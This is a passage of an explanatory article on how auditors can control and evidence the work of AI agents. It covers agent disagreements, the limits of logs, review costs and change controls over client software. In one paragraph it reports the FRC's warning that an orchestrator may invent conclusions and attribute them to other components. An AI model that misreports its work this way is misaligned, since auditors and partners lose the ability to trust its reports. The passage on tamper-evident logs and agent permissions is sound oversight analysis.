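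The system should preserve disagreements between agents. The FRC suggests having a model attempt a task several times, or using different models, and then choosing the best answer or combining the answers. This reduces random errors but can hide an important objection. If two agents accept the revenue from the yearly plan and a third objects that the company has provided only three months of service, the combined answer would probably accept the revenue, and the partner might never see the objection. The FRC also warns that an orchestrator may invent conclusions and attribute them to other components. The system should therefore save the agents' individual answers before combining them, and the audit file should state who resolved a significant disagreement and why.

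The FRC lets the team judge whether to document every run of a tool or only the last. If the runs produce materially different results, documenting only the last would be hard to defend, because the file might leave out contrary evidence.

The file should also name the person who made each significant judgement, such as when the company earns revenue from a yearly contract. That person needs enough expertise to reject the agents' answer. Babington told the Financial Times, in the article The Irish Times carried, that auditors must be able to "challenge its outputs and stand behind the evidence".

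### Why a complete log does not prove a conclusion

Burnet said that KPMG's system provided "full visibility and full traceability" of its agents' work, according to The Irish Times. This is KPMG's own claim, and no outside assessment of it has been published.

Even a complete log records only what the agents did, and their conclusion can still be wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that influences a conclusion and evidence that supports it. For example, an agent may read clause 4 of a yearly contract, cite it, and conclude that the company earns the revenue on the invoice date. The log would correctly link the conclusion to clause 4, but the clause might specify only when the customer has to pay.

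A log also doesn't show which documents an agent should have opened. In Huang and colleagues' tests, some agents missed the full shipping log. A reviewer with a complete record of what those agents read would notice the mistake only if they knew the shipping log existed.

The trail may also lead to a forged document. James Polson, an audit partner at Deloitte, told City AM that advances in AI increase the risk of falsified evidence. Shaunak said that his firm had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. An auditor can reduce this risk by getting records directly from a bank or customer, but more detailed logs of how an agent read a forged invoice would not help.

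Someone could also alter the log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident records. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tested the complete chain from sources to conclusion. They selected the works by following citations rather than searching exhaustively, so better systems may exist.

### Whether review removes the saving

Agents may save no time if people have to check all their work thoroughly. Suppose a procedure takes staff 300 hours without agents. If staff redo all of the agents' work, the firm still pays for 300 hours, plus the agents. Having staff only glance at the results would save most of those hours, but the review would then provide little assurance.

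The FRC replies that review may be less extensive if the tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it properly. Whether this saves money depends on how often the firm uses the tool. Suppose certification takes 2,000 hours and allows the firm to replace the 300 hours of work with 60 hours of review. If the firm uses the tool on 200 audits, certification adds 10 hours to each, and the firm saves 230 hours per audit. If it uses the tool on five, certification adds 400 hours to each, and the firm would have spent less time without the agents. The firm must use the tool on at least nine audits to save time overall, and on more if it has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

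Small firms may therefore have to rely more on review. DataSnipper similarly says that a large firm that builds its own tool may invest more in testing, while a firm that buys its tool does more review, and that both can comply.

Having an auditor read the documents is sometimes cheaper than strong certification. In the FRC's board-minutes example, the firm considers whether a more complex tool could spare the auditor from reading the minutes. It doubts that current models are consistent enough and decides that reading the minutes is more efficient. That is plausible for a few dozen pages, but reading 10,000 contracts would be too expensive, so for contracts the auditor has to rely more on testing the tool.

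The reply is convincing for work that resembles the test cases, such as matching invoices to payments. It is much weaker for anything new at the client, because the tests may not have covered it. A firm could reasonably review routine matching lightly and use some of the saved hours to work on the yearly plan. It would still save time, but much less than the difference between an agent's ten minutes on a workpaper and an auditor's several hours.

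### When the client's agents change its software

Even if the firm controls its own agents well, they may be reading figures from a program that the client's agents have altered. The FRC expects companies to keep effective oversight and control where they use AI in financial reporting, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026). To rely on the controls over the invoicing program, the auditor needs evidence that the maintenance company kept control of its agents throughout the year.

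| What the auditor needs | How to test it | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of changes to the program, its settings and its data | Take the versions that ran in production and trace each back to the list | An unlisted change alters revenue for part of the year |
| Agents' identities and permissions, and who can edit their instructions | Compare the company's list with the access system's own records | One engineer controls both the agent that writes changes and the agent that approves them |
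| Approvals | Check that a person with authority approved the exact version that went live | The code changes after the approval |
| Model versions, with dates | Compare the provenance records with the vendor's notices | The auditor tests an agent's work in spring and wrongly assumes that it worked the same way in autumn |
| Evidence that nobody altered the logs | Verify the signatures, or compare the logs with a copy that agents and developers cannot edit | Someone removes an unauthorised change from every other record |

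The auditor has to start from the live system to test whether the list of changes is complete. A sample from the list can show whether the listed changes were approved, but it can't include a change that somebody left off.

Model versions matter most if an agent operates a control, for example by approving routine changes. If the vendor replaced the model on 1 July, evidence that the control worked before then provides little assurance about the second half of the year, so the auditor should test both periods.

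Even perfect records would not show that the program is correct. For the yearly plan, they might consist of a request from sales, passing tests, a developer's valid approval and an unaltered log. The approval would at least give the auditor a reason to recalculate the revenue, because it would show that nobody with accounting knowledge had approved the change.

If some records are missing, the auditor can look for substitutes, such as the hosting company's release records or old backups of the program. If there are none, the auditor cannot rely on the controls over changes for the period affected, or on a baseline from an earlier year. In the earlier example of the audit risk model, control risk would rise from 0.5 to 1, so the auditor would have to lower detection risk from 10% to 5% to keep audit risk at 5%.

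For yearly contracts, the auditor can recalculate revenue from the signed contracts without using the client's program. This would be harder if the client charged by usage and only its own software recorded that usage. The auditor might then have nothing reliable to recalculate from, and might have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

The auditor also has to tell the board about any significant weakness in the company's controls. Altered logs are more worrying than missing ones, because someone may have been hiding a change. Ankura's *Fraud Risk And Failure To Prevent Fraud Through The Auditor’s Lens* (2026) explains that concerns about fraud or the effectiveness of controls affect the scope, depth and length of an audit.

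In Britain, missing records may also affect what the company and its auditor publish. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. According to Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*, the auditor must consider whether this declaration is materially inconsistent with what they learned during the audit, but does not audit the declaration itself. The auditor's report must also explain how the company's internal controls affected the audit.

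The declaration covers the controls on a single date, but the auditor may need to rely on them for the whole year. A company that started keeping proper change records in December could truthfully declare on 31 December that its controls were effective, even if nobody could determine what its agents had changed in September.
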